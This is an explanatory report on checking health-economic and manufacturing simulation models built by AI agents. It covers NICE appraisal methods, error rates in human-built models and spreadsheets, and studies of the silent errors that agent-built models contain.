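# Verifying simulation models built by AI agents before anyone relies on them

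## What a decision model is and what it means to check one

A decision model is a computer model that estimates the consequences of several options so that someone can choose between them. Health services use decision models to decide which drugs to pay for, and manufacturers use them to compare factory layouts before moving any machines. Decision makers rarely have all the facts they want. A trial may follow patients for two years when a drug's costs and benefits last for thirty, and no firm can build four factories to find out which works best. A model uses the available measurements to estimate what would happen under each option.

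Much of the public evidence about checking such models comes from health economics, where outsiders can examine and criticise them. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether the health service should pay for a new treatment. A company submits its evidence and usually a model, an independent academic team called an external review group examines both, and a committee decides. Regulations require the health service to fund a treatment that NICE recommends, normally within three months (NICE, 2022). A fault in the model can therefore waste public money or keep a useful drug from patients.

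### QALYs, ICERs and the threshold

A committee comparing a cancer drug with an asthma inhaler needs one unit of benefit for both. NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines the length of life gained from a treatment with its effect on quality of life. Each year of life gets a weight, called a utility, from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health). Four years at a utility of 0.5 make two QALYs, the same as two years in full health.

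The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER, is then the extra cost of an option divided by the extra QALYs it brings:

ICER = (cost of new option − cost of current care) ÷ (QALYs with new option − QALYs with current care)

The committee compares this figure with a threshold. NICE's standard range for technology appraisals is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, and its range for ultra-rare diseases is £100,000 to £300,000. The standard range rose after a government decision, the first to change it in the institute's 26 years. According to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, the new range replaced one of £20,000 to £30,000 on 1 April 2026, and committees have discretion within and beyond the range. An ICER of £36,000 does not automatically rule out a drug, but it makes the company's case harder.

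### A three-state model, worked through

The most common way to estimate a treatment's ICER is with a cohort model, and the easiest kind to follow is a Markov model. It moves a group of people between health states in fixed time steps, with set probabilities. In the basic version, a person's chance of moving to another state depends only on their current state, not on how long they have been in it.

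An example model follows 1,000 people who all start in a state called Well. Each year a Well person has a 0.10 risk of becoming Sick and a 0.02 risk of dying. A Sick person has a 0.20 risk of dying, and nobody recovers. A new drug halves the risk of going from Well to Sick and changes no other risk. A year spent Well has a utility of 0.9 and a year spent Sick 0.5. Care for a Sick person costs £5,000 a year, and the drug costs £2,000 a year for as long as the person stays Well. The model runs for three years and counts people at the end of each year. It applies no discounting, so a pound or a QALY in the third year has the same value as one in the first.

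Under usual care, 100 people fall ill in the first year and 20 die, which leaves 880 Well. In the second year, 88 of those 880 fall ill and 17.6 die, while 20 of the 100 Sick people die. The Sick group is now 80 + 88 = 168. Fractions appear because a cohort model tracks average numbers of people rather than individuals. Repeating the step gives the full table.

| End of year | Usual care: Well | Sick | Dead | Drug: Well | Sick | Dead |
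|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1,000.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 880.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 930.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 774.4 | 168.0 | 57.6 | 864.9 | 86.5 | 48.6 |
| 3 | 681.5 | 211.8 | 106.7 | 804.4 | 112.4 | 83.2 |

Adding up each column, Well and Sick, for years 1 to 3 and dividing each total by 1,000 gives the average time a patient spends in each state. Multiplying these times by each state's utility and cost gives the QALYs and the cost in pounds.

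| Per patient | Years Well | Years Sick | QALYs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 2.336 | 0.480 | 2.342 | £2,399 |
| Drug | 2.599 | 0.249 | 2.464 | £6,443 |
| Difference | +0.263 | −0.231 | +0.122 | +£4,044 |

The ICER is £33,257 per QALY. Dividing the rounded figures in the table gives about £33,100. Most of the QALY gain comes from time spent Well instead of Sick, since the drug extends life by only about 12 days per patient within the three years.

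The drug's ICER of £33,300 is within NICE's present range and above the top of the old one. An error that raised it by a little over 5% would push it past £35,000, the top of the present range, so even a small fault in the model could change the decision. The same fault would probably not change the decision if the ICER were £8,000.

### Other kinds of model

Cancer appraisals often use a partitioned survival model instead. The analyst fits one curve to the share of patients still alive and another to the share alive without disease progression. The gap between the curves is the share living with progressed disease. In the usual-care half of the table, 893 people are alive after three years and 681 of them are Well, so 212 must be Sick. These counts match the Markov version, but the model contains no risk of moving from one state to another. That suits cancer trials, which commonly report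 those two curves. It becomes awkward when the analyst has to extend the curves beyond the trial, because the model does not describe how patients get from one state to the next.

A discrete-event simulation usually follows individuals and advances from one event to the next, such as a part leaving a machine or a patient leaving a hospital bed. The program draws arrival times, service times and routes from statistical distributions (Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*), so two runs can give different answers and the analyst has to average over many. The extra work is worthwhile when individuals compete for something. A queue forms because someone else is using the machine, and a cohort table can't represent this because it doesn't track individuals separately.

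Health economists seldom simulate individual patients. *Economic Modeling Approaches in Recent NICE HTAs* (Huntington, Gao and Gunsoy, 2026) reviewed NICE guidance from January to June 2026 and found 34 appraisals of medicines with an economic model. Of these, 27 used cohort models such as Markov or partitioned survival models, three simulated individuals, and four used decision trees, which branch into possible outcomes with a probability on each branch. Over a longer period, *Patient-Level Simulations in NICE Technology Appraisals* counted 16 models that simulated individual patients among 341 appraisals, and only two of the 16 were plain discrete-event simulations. The evidence on checking models in health economics is therefore mostly about cohort models, and the better evidence for discrete-event models comes from manufacturing and business processes.

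### Verification and validation

The figure of £33,300 could be wrong in two quite different ways.

Verification is the search for places where the program might not do what its specification requires. The specification is the written statement of the model's structure, rules and inputs. Suppose the programmer had halved the risk of dying while Well as well as the risk of falling ill. The specification rules that out, so anyone could find the fault by comparing the code with the specification, without knowing anything about the disease. The model would still run and print a believable ICER, which makes this a silent error.

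The program might also be perfect and the specification wrong. Suppose the drug stops working after the first year but patients keep taking it. Running the same model with the usual risks in years two and three cuts the gain to 0.065 QALYs, raises the extra cost to £4,394, and roughly doubles the ICER to £67,400. Reading the code would not reveal this error, because the code correctly implements the specification, so finding it requires knowledge of the drug. Checking for this kind of error is part of validation, which *AdViSHE* (Vemer, Corro Ramos and colleagues, 2015) defines as evaluating whether a model is a "proper and sufficient representation" of its system in view of a specific application. "Proper" means that the model agrees with what people know about the system, and "sufficient" means that its results can serve as a solid basis for the decision. The second condition makes validity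 depend on the model's purpose. The three-state model might be good enough to show that the drug costs more than it saves but far too crude to set its price.

The vocabulary in the field is less tidy than this. The usual list of kinds of validity comes from Eddy, Hollingworth and colleagues, in *Model Transparency and Validation* (2012), who wrote it for a joint task force of two professional societies, the International Society for Pharmacoeconomics and Outcomes Research (ISPOR) and the Society for Medical Decision Making (SMDM). They name five kinds, and verification is one of them:

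- Face validity: experts evaluate the structure, data sources, assumptions and results. A clinician shown the three-state model would probably ask at once why nobody recovers.
- Internal validity, or verification: someone checks that the coding is accurate. Each row of the table must add up to 1,000 people in each arm, for instance, though plenty of wrong programs would pass that test.
- Cross validity: someone compares the results with those of other models of the same problem.
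- External validity: someone compares the results with real-world results. The model puts 21% of patients in the Sick state after three years of usual care, and a patient register could show whether that is about right.
- Predictive validity: someone compares the model's forecasts with events that they then observe prospectively.

A company that reports having "validated" its model may have done any of these, so a reviewer needs to ask which. Eddy and colleagues call external and predictive validity the strongest forms, but they are also the hardest to establish in time. A register can provide data on usual care, but none covers patients on a new drug before launch, and the most important forecast may take ten years to check. Most of the checks a reviewer can do before a decision are therefore of the first three kinds.

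Agreement with real totals can also mislead. Feldkamp and colleagues describe a forest fire simulation that burns the right number of trees but spreads the fire in the wrong direction, because the program mishandles the effect of wind on embers. Someone using it to decide which village to evacuate could choose the wrong one. Similarly, a health model can match total deaths but have people dying from the wrong health state, which would distort the estimated value of any drug that acts on only one state.

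### What changes when an agent writes the model

An AI agent here is a language model that can write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. NICE's HTA Lab, which tests new assessment methods, tried using one to build decision models with Estima Scientific, a company that works on such tools, and reported the results in *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025). Estima gave its tool a short outline of a published NICE model in a Word file and the input values in a spreadsheet. The tool built the model piece by piece in the programming language R, ran automatic sense checks along the way, and wrote a technical report on the model. The run took 24 minutes with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from early 2025. Three simpler decision models took less time, the fastest nine minutes. Estima said preparing the inputs took under half an hour.

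A person then read all 1,500 lines of the code and found three errors. Yet total costs and QALYs differed from the original by 37%, and by 23% with the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. Estima, which developed the tool, attributed most of the gap to differences in assumptions and modelling approach rather than coding errors. NICE's report doesn't include the supporting detail, but the explanation is plausible because a short outline leaves many choices to the tool. Neither version changed the conclusion about cost-effectiveness, but NICE called the deviations substantial and warned that such differences could matter in other cases.

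The speed is welcome, but it removes a check that came with the weeks of work. When an economist builds a model by hand, at least one person has thought about every formula and tends to notice when a number looks odd. Economists make mistakes too, and human-built models have a poor record, but the economist can answer questions about why a line is there. With an agent-built model, the reviewer may be the first person to work through the code, and if the reviewer skips it, nobody will have done so. NICE strongly recommends line-by-line quality control, in keeping with the standard for human-built models, though the reason it gives is the risk that deviations as large as those in its test could affect a decision. It also holds the submitting company fully accountable for everything in its submission.

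An agent also writes new code each time, so two runs on the same outline can produce different programs, with different choices wherever the outline leaves them open. Even a careful check of one program therefore reveals little about the next. Human modellers often start afresh too. According to NICE's *Use of disease-specific reference models in economic evaluations* (2025), a different team usually builds the model for each piece of guidance, even within one disease. But human modellers do draw on precedent. Huntington and colleagues found that companies justified their model structures by earlier appraisals or published models, by expert opinion, or by fit with the trial, so a reviewer often meets a familiar design.

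Building models faster does not by itself make reviewing them faster. In 2015 Vemer and colleagues reported that independent experts in the UK had eight weeks to validate a company's model, which was generous by international standards, and that the Dutch agency had three weeks. Those timetables were based on the assumption that models were slow and expensive to produce.

### How far agencies have met AI-built models

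In October 2025, NICE stated that it "has not knowingly been presented with" company models developed using generative AI, and added that this was likely to change. It could have received such models without knowing, because finished code doesn't always show who or what wrote it.

Evidence since then points to AI use that agencies mostly cannot see. Yap, Awasthi and colleagues, in *Infrequent and Limited to Literature Reviews* (2026), searched the committee papers of 142 cancer submissions to NICE published between 2022 and 2025 and confirmed AI use in five, always for literature reviews and never for a model. But the search could only find what companies had disclosed, and only one set of papers stated that no AI was used. Many of the submissions also predate AI agents that could build a model. However, NICE's delivery plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*,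 says that industry has identified several uses for AI in health technology assessment and that NICE believes industry is already using it. The plan does not say whether those uses include building models.

NICE has not yet reported a live appraisal that relied on an openly AI-built model, but it is preparing for one. NICE's *HTA Lab projects* describes two pilots that run alongside the standard process and cannot affect published guidance. In one, a company prepares an AI-assisted version of a past submission, including building and validating the model. In the other, an external review group examines an AI-assisted submission by its standard methods, with attention to how well those methods detect errors and how much human work they need. NICE expects the pilots to produce a transparency checklist for companies that use AI. In its delivery plan, it also promises a wider framework of methods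 for AI in evidence by March 2027.

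## How often human-built models are wrong and what reviewers caught

Nearly every company model in the appraisals that NICE completed in 2017 contained technical errors, meaning faults in the numbers, formulas or code rather than assumptions experts might dispute. Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues (2020) reviewed the public documents of all 41 single technology appraisals from that year, each covering one medicine for one use, in *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models*. Only two appraisals had no reported error.

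| Reported errors | Appraisals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5% |
| One to four | 19 | 46% |
| Five to nine | 16 | 39% |
| More than ten | 4 | 10% |

Transcription errors and logic errors were the most common, at 29% each, followed by computational errors at 25%. In the three-state model, typing £500 instead of £5,000 for a year's care of a Sick person would be a silent transcription error. It would raise the ICER from £33,300 to £41,800, well above NICE's range. The earlier example, in which the programmer also halves the risk of dying while Well, is a silent logic error that lowers the ICER to £24,200.

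Companies had validated all 41 models in at least one way before submitting them, though that could mean only that clinicians had approved the structure. From 2017, companies could also pay NICE for an independent check of a model, but few did. *Minimizing the Risk of Mistakes in HTA* (Barham, 2021) reported one use in 2019/20 and four up to October 2020.

In eight of the 41 appraisals, the errors were notable enough for NICE to mention in its final document, and NICE recommended the drug in all eight. The review groups may have caught the errors in time for the committees to decide on corrected figures. Nobody knows what the committees would have decided without the corrections, so the recommendations don't show that the errors were harmless.

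### Why one count gives 38% and another 95%

Trueman and Livings (2013), in *Technical Errors in Cost-Effectiveness Models*, searched the guidance from 102 completed NICE appraisals and found technical errors in 39 (38%). Radeva and colleagues later found errors in 39 of 41 appraisals (95%). Most of the difference probably comes from what each team counted.

An error appears in NICE's guidance only if the external review group notices it and writes it down, and the committee then thinks it worth discussing. Trueman and Livings included an appraisal only if the review group had found an error and the guidance noted it at committee level. Radeva and colleagues used a wider range of NICE's public documents, so they could count a wrong cell that the review group fixed in one line and the committee never discussed.

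Their rate would have been 20% if they had counted only appraisals that still had an error in the final document. The two studies differ even more in the number of errors per appraisal. Trueman and Livings found 47 errors in 102 appraisals, fewer than one for every two. Even if every appraisal in Radeva's table had the lowest number in its band, the total would be about 140 errors in 41 appraisals, more than three each.

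The fall from 38% to 20% is weak evidence of progress because the two figures use similar but not identical rules, and the later one depends on eight appraisals from a single year.

The mix of errors also differed between the two studies. Of the errors that Trueman and Livings found, 47% were in computation, 17% in logic, 13% in transcription and 9% in data handling, and the rest had no clear cause. Transcription errors may be less likely to reach a committee, or the two teams may have classified similar mistakes differently. Trueman and Livings couldn't measure how much the errors mattered, because corrected models often contained other changes.

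### Wrong sums and doubtful assumptions

Calculation errors look rare in the Australian record. Hill, Mitchell and Henry (2000), in *Problems with the interpretation of pharmacoeconomic analyses*, reviewed all 326 major submissions that drug companies made to the country's public drug scheme between 1994 and 1997. They found 249 significant problems in 218 of the submissions (67%), and only nine were serious calculation errors. Of the rest, 154 concerned how well the drug worked compared with its alternatives, 71 concerned the modelling, including clinical assumptions and cost estimates, and 15 were disagreements about which treatment to compare the drug with.

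Australian companies did not necessarily make fewer arithmetic errors. Hill and colleagues counted a problem only if both the government's evaluators and a technical subcommittee thought it had a significant bearing on the decision. A wrong formula that changed the ICER by £50 would not have qualified, but a count like Radeva's would include it. Hill and colleagues considered 64% of the problems avoidable, and warned that many organisations, including peer-reviewed journals, might lack the resources for such intensive checking.

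Reviewers still find problems in how submissions compare treatments. In November 2026, Wynne-McHardy, Hansson Hedblom and colleagues presented *Prioritising Pre-Submission Investment*, an analysis of NICE committee papers from 2025. Submissions with problems in estimating treatment effects across different studies tended to attract more criticism overall and had lower odds of a recommendation. The analysis covers criticism of methods, not technical errors, so it can't be used to update Radeva's figures.

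English review groups also change assumptions more often than they fix outright mistakes. *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) examined 100 NICE appraisals from 2009 to 2014 and classified the 798 new analyses that review groups ran on company models, spread over 93 reports. In 35% of the reports, the group fixed something it considered "unequivocally wrong" in the model. In 18% it corrected a departure from NICE's rules or from good practice. In 89% it changed a matter of judgement, replacing the company's defensible choice with another reasonable one. Nearly half the reports also contained the group's own preferred version of the main result.

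Carroll and colleagues quote examples from two appraisals in which the fixes hardly moved the ICER:

| Appraisal | What the review group changed | Category | Effect on the ICER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Applied a percentage to the right group of patients | Error | +£19 |
| A | Discounted future costs and QALYs annually, as UK practice requires | Departure from rules | +£370 |
| A | Gave two states of remission the same utility | Judgement | about +11% |
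| B | Corrected the arithmetic for the share of patients who get later drugs | Error | +£85 |
| B | Made all its changes together | Group's preferred version | +£13,507 |

In appraisal B, of the cancer drug pemetrexed, the arithmetic error raised the ICER from £33,732 to £33,817. All the group's changes together raised it to £47,239. These examples may not be typical. Carroll and colleagues suggested measuring how unequivocal errors affect companies' ICERs.

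At least one analysis by the review groups clearly influenced 72% of the draft recommendations that followed such analyses and 47% of the final ones. The share was lower for final recommendations partly because companies had redone their analyses by then and, in 23 appraisals, had also offered a price reduction. These percentages combine every kind of analysis, so they don't show how often fixing an error changed a recommendation. Much of the influence probably came from analyses that tested judgements, which nearly all the reports included.

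Set side by side, the counts fall as the rule for counting an error gets stricter:

| Count | What qualifies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Radeva and colleagues, 41 NICE appraisals | Any technical error reported in public documents | 95% |
| Trueman and Livings, 102 NICE appraisals | Technical error noted at committee level | 38% |
| Carroll and colleagues, 93 review group reports | Unequivocal error that the group fixed to produce a new ICER | 35% |
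| Radeva and colleagues, 41 NICE appraisals | Error mentioned in the final document | 20% |
| Hill and colleagues, 326 Australian submissions | Calculation error with a significant bearing on the decision | under 3% |

### What modellers call an error

Modellers do not agree on what counts as an error. For *Avoiding and identifying errors in health technology assessment models*, Chilcott, Tappenden and colleagues (2010) interviewed 12 people who built health models in universities and commercial firms. The interviewees broadly agreed that whether a fault was an error depended partly on its effect on the decision, but they had no common language and disagreed about which faults counted.

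The interviewees tended to leave out matters of judgement when asked to define an error, and talked about slips and lapses, such as a mistyped number or a forgotten step. But slips and lapses took up less than 20% of their later discussion of the types of error. About 70% of the discussion of what might lead to a bad decision concerned how modellers define the question and decide what the model should represent. The interviewees were describing their own experience, so these percentages measure how much they discussed each topic rather than how often each fault occurs.

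Chilcott and colleagues sorted the faults into six areas, following a model from the first discussion of the problem to the final presentation:

- The description of the decision problem: the model might compare a new drug with a treatment that doctors no longer use.
- The structure: the three-state model has no route from Sick back to Well, which would be wrong for a disease from which people recover.
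- The use of evidence: an analyst might take a risk measured over five years and apply it every year.
- The implementation: a formula might point to the wrong cell.
- The operation: someone might run the model with settings left over from an earlier test.
- The presentation and understanding of results: a reader might take an average over all patients as the result for a subgroup.

Only faults in the implementation category are bugs in the ordinary sense, the kind verification is meant to catch. Chilcott and colleagues suggested talking about modelling "risks" instead of errors, partly because so many modelling faults involve judgement.

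They also saw little evidence that models were becoming more reliable. They cited a later Australian review that found flaws in 203 of 247 models (82%), and took this as a sign that things had got worse since Hill's review. However, a model "flawed in some respect" may be a less serious case than a submission with a significant problem.

### Errors that changed published results

A single wrong entry can matter much more than the examples from NICE suggest. *Nadofaragene Firadenovec and Oportuzumab Monatox for BCG-Unresponsive, Non-Muscle Invasive Bladder Cancer* (Atlas, Touchette and colleagues, 2020) assessed two new drugs for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that shares the initials ICER with the ratio. A university team in Chicago built the model, and the non-profit's director of health economics oversaw the analysis. The non-profit uses such models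 to suggest the highest price a manufacturer should charge. The report of 17 December 2020 put that price at $121,000 to $201,000 a year for nadofaragene firadenovec.

Four weeks later the organisation announced that the model contained a data entry error. The corrected range was $158,600 to $262,000, about 30% higher at both ends (ICER, 2021). The error affected the results for patients with one form of the disease, Ta or T1 tumours. The original range had looked believable, especially since the range for the other drug was $92,800 to $162,100.

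ICER's *Updating Assessments* describes repeated staff reviews, separate checks by outsiders, public drafts, and an offer to let manufacturers test the model before the final report. If all those steps applied in 2020, none of them caught the error. Atlas and colleagues had already corrected the model's estimates once, in November, when the changes were small.

ICER's correction was incomplete. The updated summary (ICER, 2020) gave the new range in the section on prices but kept the old upper figure, $200,900, in the key findings at the front, so anyone who read only the first page would have seen the wrong number.

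The error did not change a vote, because the organisation's panel does not vote on value for money before a drug has a US price. It could still have affected negotiations. Barham cites a 2020 survey of 30 American payers in which half used the organisation's reports when discussing prices and rebates.

Chilcott and colleagues describe an older error that lasted much longer. Neuhauser and Lewicki had estimated that the sixth in a series of tests for hidden blood in the stool cost an extra $47 million for each additional case of bowel cancer it detected. Brown and Burrows later traced this figure to a misinterpretation of how the test performs, and their corrected estimate was much lower. But the $47 million figure had become a favourite classroom example of why extra costs and benefits matter, and leading textbooks still used it in 2010.

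### How many errors people make

Researchers need tasks with known answers to measure how many errors people make. The best evidence comes from experiments with spreadsheets, which were the main software for health models when Chilcott and colleagues wrote. Participants build a spreadsheet to solve a written problem, and the researchers check every cell against the correct solution. Under the counting rule in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), an error counts once, in the cell where it occurs, even if someone copies it elsewhere or other cells depend on it.

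*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that 967 people working alone in 14 such experiments made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. Programmers make errors at a similar rate, in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines in four large collections of industry data.

A rate of 3.9% sounds tolerable until one considers how many cells contribute to a result. If each cell has the same independent chance *p* of an error, and the result depends on *n* cells, then:

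chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Error rate per cell | Result depends on 25 cells | Result depends on 100 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.39% | 9% | 32% |

The three-state model needs about 30 formulas. If someone typed each one separately and made errors at the average rate, the first draft would have a 70% chance of containing at least one error. Copying a correct formula down a column lowers the risk, but real models have far more than 30 formulas.

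Experience and confidence do little to prevent spreadsheet errors. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) reports no significant difference in error rates among undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience, and business students with at least 250 hours of it. In another experiment, the typical participant guessed that there was a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% had made one. Working in groups helped more. Of 35 students who built a spreadsheet alone, 86% got it wrong, compared with 27% of 15 groups of three.

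Most participants in these experiments were students solving small problems, so the rates may not carry over exactly to professional health economists. But professional spreadsheets also often contain errors. Panko's 2016 review lists 85 working spreadsheets that inspectors examined intensively, usually for several days each, and 94% contained errors. Two accounting firms examined 45 of these, counting only major errors or results off by at least 5%, and found them in 91%.

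### How many errors inspectors find

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. In nine spreadsheet experiments with over 1,000 participants, inspectors found 60% of the errors on average. The rate was similar for errors that people had made naturally in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), where human inspectors found 54 of 97 (56%). The two programs in that study, which scan for suspicious patterns, found almost none.

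Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. They inspected it alone, then again in groups of three. Working alone they found 63% of the errors, and the groups found 83%. The groups found more because they combined their members' separate lists. They found no new errors when they met, and one group left out an error that a member had already found.

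If three inspectors each missed 37% of the errors independently, all three would miss only about 5% (0.37³), and together they would find 95%. The real groups found 83% because some errors are hard for everyone to find. A third reader with the same training as the first two therefore adds less than they would if misses were independent.

Inspectors find nearly 90% of typing and pointing errors in short formulas, but a much smaller share of logic errors and omissions, which leave no faulty cell to look at. In another experiment that Panko reviews, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying difficulty. Fewer than 60% of them caught even the simplest, fewer than 10% caught each of the three hardest, and nobody found all 14.

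Careful inspection is also slow. In software, where this practice is most developed, teams get the best results at about 100 lines an hour, and attention drops sharply after an hour. At that pace, one person would need 15 one-hour sessions to read the 1,500 lines of code from NICE's test with Estima. Even then, a lone inspector typically finds only 20% to 40% of the errors, while a team finds 60% to 80%.

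Many modellers look over the results to see whether they are reasonable, which is much quicker. Panko recommends doing this, but not relying on it alone. He argues that people are poor at spotting wrong numbers by eye, and that finding one or two makes them think they have found them all.

### The errors nobody found

The NICE and Australian counts include only errors that somebody found. None of those studies tested reviewers with planted errors, so the number they missed is unknown. If review groups caught 60% of errors, like the average participant in the spreadsheet experiments, a model with six reported errors would contain about ten. The two 2017 appraisals with no reported errors may also have contained some, since at the same rate a model with three errors would have none reported about 6% of the time.

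These are only illustrations. A review group has several specialists and knows the disease area, so it may do much better than students with a spreadsheet. But it also has a deadline and a lot of clinical evidence to read, and it may not report a fault that changes nothing.

The number of errors found also depends on how long people look. In Panko's comparison, spreadsheet inspections that took about a week each found errors in 1.2% to 2.5% of cells, while a study that spent just over three hours on each spreadsheet found errors in 0.9%. The spreadsheets were different, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in their actual error rates.

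Two people who inspect the same model separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds ten errors, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second person found four of the first person's ten, which suggests that the second person catches about 40% of errors. Their eight errors would then be 40% of the total, so the model contains about 20. Together the two found 14, so about six remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both people tend to find the easy errors, which makes their lists overlap more than they would by chance.

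Panko points out that none of the inspections of working spreadsheets used this method, although it needs only a second inspector and two separate lists. NICE's test with Estima didn't use it either, so the three errors its one reader found are a minimum.

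## What goes wrong in models built by AI agents

The clearest count of errors in agent-built models comes from manufacturing. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) gave the language models Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tasks with known answers, which required them to build discrete-event simulations from short written descriptions. The agents worked in SimuLean, a simulator that the researchers designed for AI agents. An agent uses commands instead of code to place machines, buffers and operators, connect them and run the resulting model.

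The 18 tasks range from a single machine to two real production lines described in public data. Others involve operators who take breaks, machines that fail, driverless vehicles and storage racks. In a typical task, parts pass through four machines in a row, with room for three parts to wait between one machine and the next. When that space is full, the earlier machine must stop. The agent must report how many parts the line makes per hour and each machine's utilisation, meaning the share of time it is busy.

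Each agent worked alone and tried each task three times under each set of conditions, with a limit of 30 minutes per attempt. The researchers set aside four tasks while designing the commands so that they could not tailor the commands to those tasks.

### How the researchers judged a model

A separate program compared the agent's final model with one that the researchers had built for the same task. It ran each model 100 times and did not use the agent's own report. Throughput and utilisation had to agree within 5%, and queue lengths and waiting times within 15%.

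An agent's model passed only if the 90% confidence interval for its difference from the comparison model, roughly the range of differences consistent with the runs, lay entirely inside the margin. For example, a model that makes 2% more parts per hour than the comparison model passes if the interval is 1% to 3%, but fails if it is −2% to 6%, because the true difference might be above the 5% margin. An ordinary significance test would pass the model in the second case, because the interval includes zero and the runs have not shown any difference. The researchers fixed the interval rule before the main runs and set it so that a correct model would pass at least 95% of the time.

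Opus built a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts (86%), typically in about two minutes for about a dollar. The full experiment also included Sonnet and some runs with fewer tools or checks. Of its 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid model, 30 produced a silent error, and six reached the limit on how much text the agent could process. No model failed to build or crashed.

The two researchers also built models for two of the tasks by hand, which took them 12 to 14.5 minutes each. In both models, one of them entered a distribution's mean in the field for its rate and had to correct the mistake.

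### The thirty silent errors

| Error | Models |
|---|---|
| Counted the operator as busy during breaks | 15 |
| Doubled a demand that was already doubled | 9 |
| Used the wrong time unit | 3 |
| Added a priority rule that the description did not contain | 2 |
| Modelled a forklift's work differently from the description | 1 |

Half of the errors were the same mistake on one task, in which an operator serves two stations and takes breaks. The agents stopped the stations during the break but not the operator. If a part was unfinished when the break began, the operator stayed assigned to it, and the simulator recorded the break as work. The operator's utilisation came out at 94% instead of 88%, although throughput and queues were correct. A manager who saw the 94% might hire an unneeded second operator. The mistake appeared in 15 of the 18 attempts at this task, with both language models and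 every set of tools.

The researchers were partly at fault for the error of doubling demand twice. Their description said that demand "has doubled", but the starting model they supplied already contained the higher figure, and the agents doubled it again in all nine attempts. A person might have done the same, or might have asked. The agents asked no questions in any of the 243 attempts, and instead made assumptions and listed them in their reports. Without this task, Opus would have had a success rate of 91%.

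Two of the agents with the wrong time unit were looking for the best way to divide buffer space along a line. They read minutes as hours and reported a throughput 60 times too low. Their models were invalid, but the agents still found the same best division as the comparison model, so the error would not have affected a decision about where to put the buffers.

Two tasks account for 24 of the 30 errors, so a different set of tasks could have produced a very different mix. The study is good evidence that silent errors happen, but only weak evidence of how common each kind is.

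### Which checks found them

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira tried three kinds of check on the agents' models. They also planted 45 errors, such as wrong routes, capacities and units, in correct models to see how many each check would find.

| Check | Silent errors found (of 30) | Seeded errors found (of 45) | Valid models flagged (of 207) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-and-run check | 0 | 4 | 0 |
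| Eight behavioural checks | 16 | 11 | 21 |
| Comparison model | 30, by definition | 32 | 0, by definition |

The build-and-run check builds the model, runs it briefly and looks for an error message or a jam. The four seeded errors it found were all missing connections that stopped a line. A machine with the wrong capacity still runs, so the check doesn't detect that error. Without the check, Opus built 23 valid models in 27 attempts, compared with 24 with it.

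The eight behavioural checks look for results that no correct model should give, and don't need a comparison model. One checks that parts don't vanish. Another uses Little's law, which holds that the average number of parts in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. If ten parts arrive per hour and each stays for half an hour, the system should contain five parts on average.

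The checks' score of 16 out of 30 overstates how well they work. Fifteen of the 16 detections came from one check, that no operator works while the operator's station is stopped, and the researchers wrote the checks after they had seen how the agents failed. The other detection was luck, because the test of Little's law would not normally detect a wrong time unit, and the model failed it only because the run was too short. Leaving out the operator errors, the checks found one of 15. Their score of 11 out of 45 on the seeded errors is probably a better guide to how well they would detect unfamiliar faults. Precision was also low, since only 16 of the 37 models they flagged were wrong.

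If a model mistakenly uses twice the demand given in the description, it still conserves parts, obeys Little's law and is internally consistent. A reviewer can find the error only by comparing the model with the description or with another model.

The comparison check missed 13 of the seeded errors, perhaps because they changed the measured outputs by less than the allowed margins. The build-and-run check could have caught at most four of those 13, and the behavioural checks caught no errors that the other two checks missed, so at least nine seeded errors passed every check.

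Agents that simulate atoms make similar errors. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) sorts the errors of one such system, Paimon, into benign, loud and silent ones. A time step of 10 femtoseconds is a loud error because the simulation crashes at once. A time step of 3 femtoseconds is a silent error because the simulation finishes and produces believable data with the wrong thermodynamics. According to the paper, only inspecting the script can catch silent errors. The manufacturing results suggest that comparing the model with a trustworthy one can also catch them, if someone has one.

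### The same tasks in plain code

The researchers also had Opus write six of the tasks from scratch in SimPy, a Python library for discrete-event simulation. All 18 of these models were valid, compared with 15 of the 18 that it built in SimuLean. A typical attempt with SimPy took 32 seconds instead of 109, and the agent processed less than a thirtieth as much text.

All three failures in SimuLean were the operator error, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). The instructions also differed. The agent that wrote code received a definition of every output, and utilisation was defined as time "busy working on a part", which almost rules out counting a break. That wording may have prevented the most common error in the study, although the researchers did not test its effect separately.

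The SimPy models are harder to review than the SimuLean ones because each is about 100 lines of new code. The agents used only commands in 105 of the 108 SimuLean attempts with the full set of tools, so those models combine parts that the researchers had already tested, and every step is recorded. A reviewer still has to check how the parts are arranged and whether the numbers are right. The six tasks were also small, and none needed the features that a simulator supplies ready-made, such as vehicles that share aisles.

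### Rebuilding published health models

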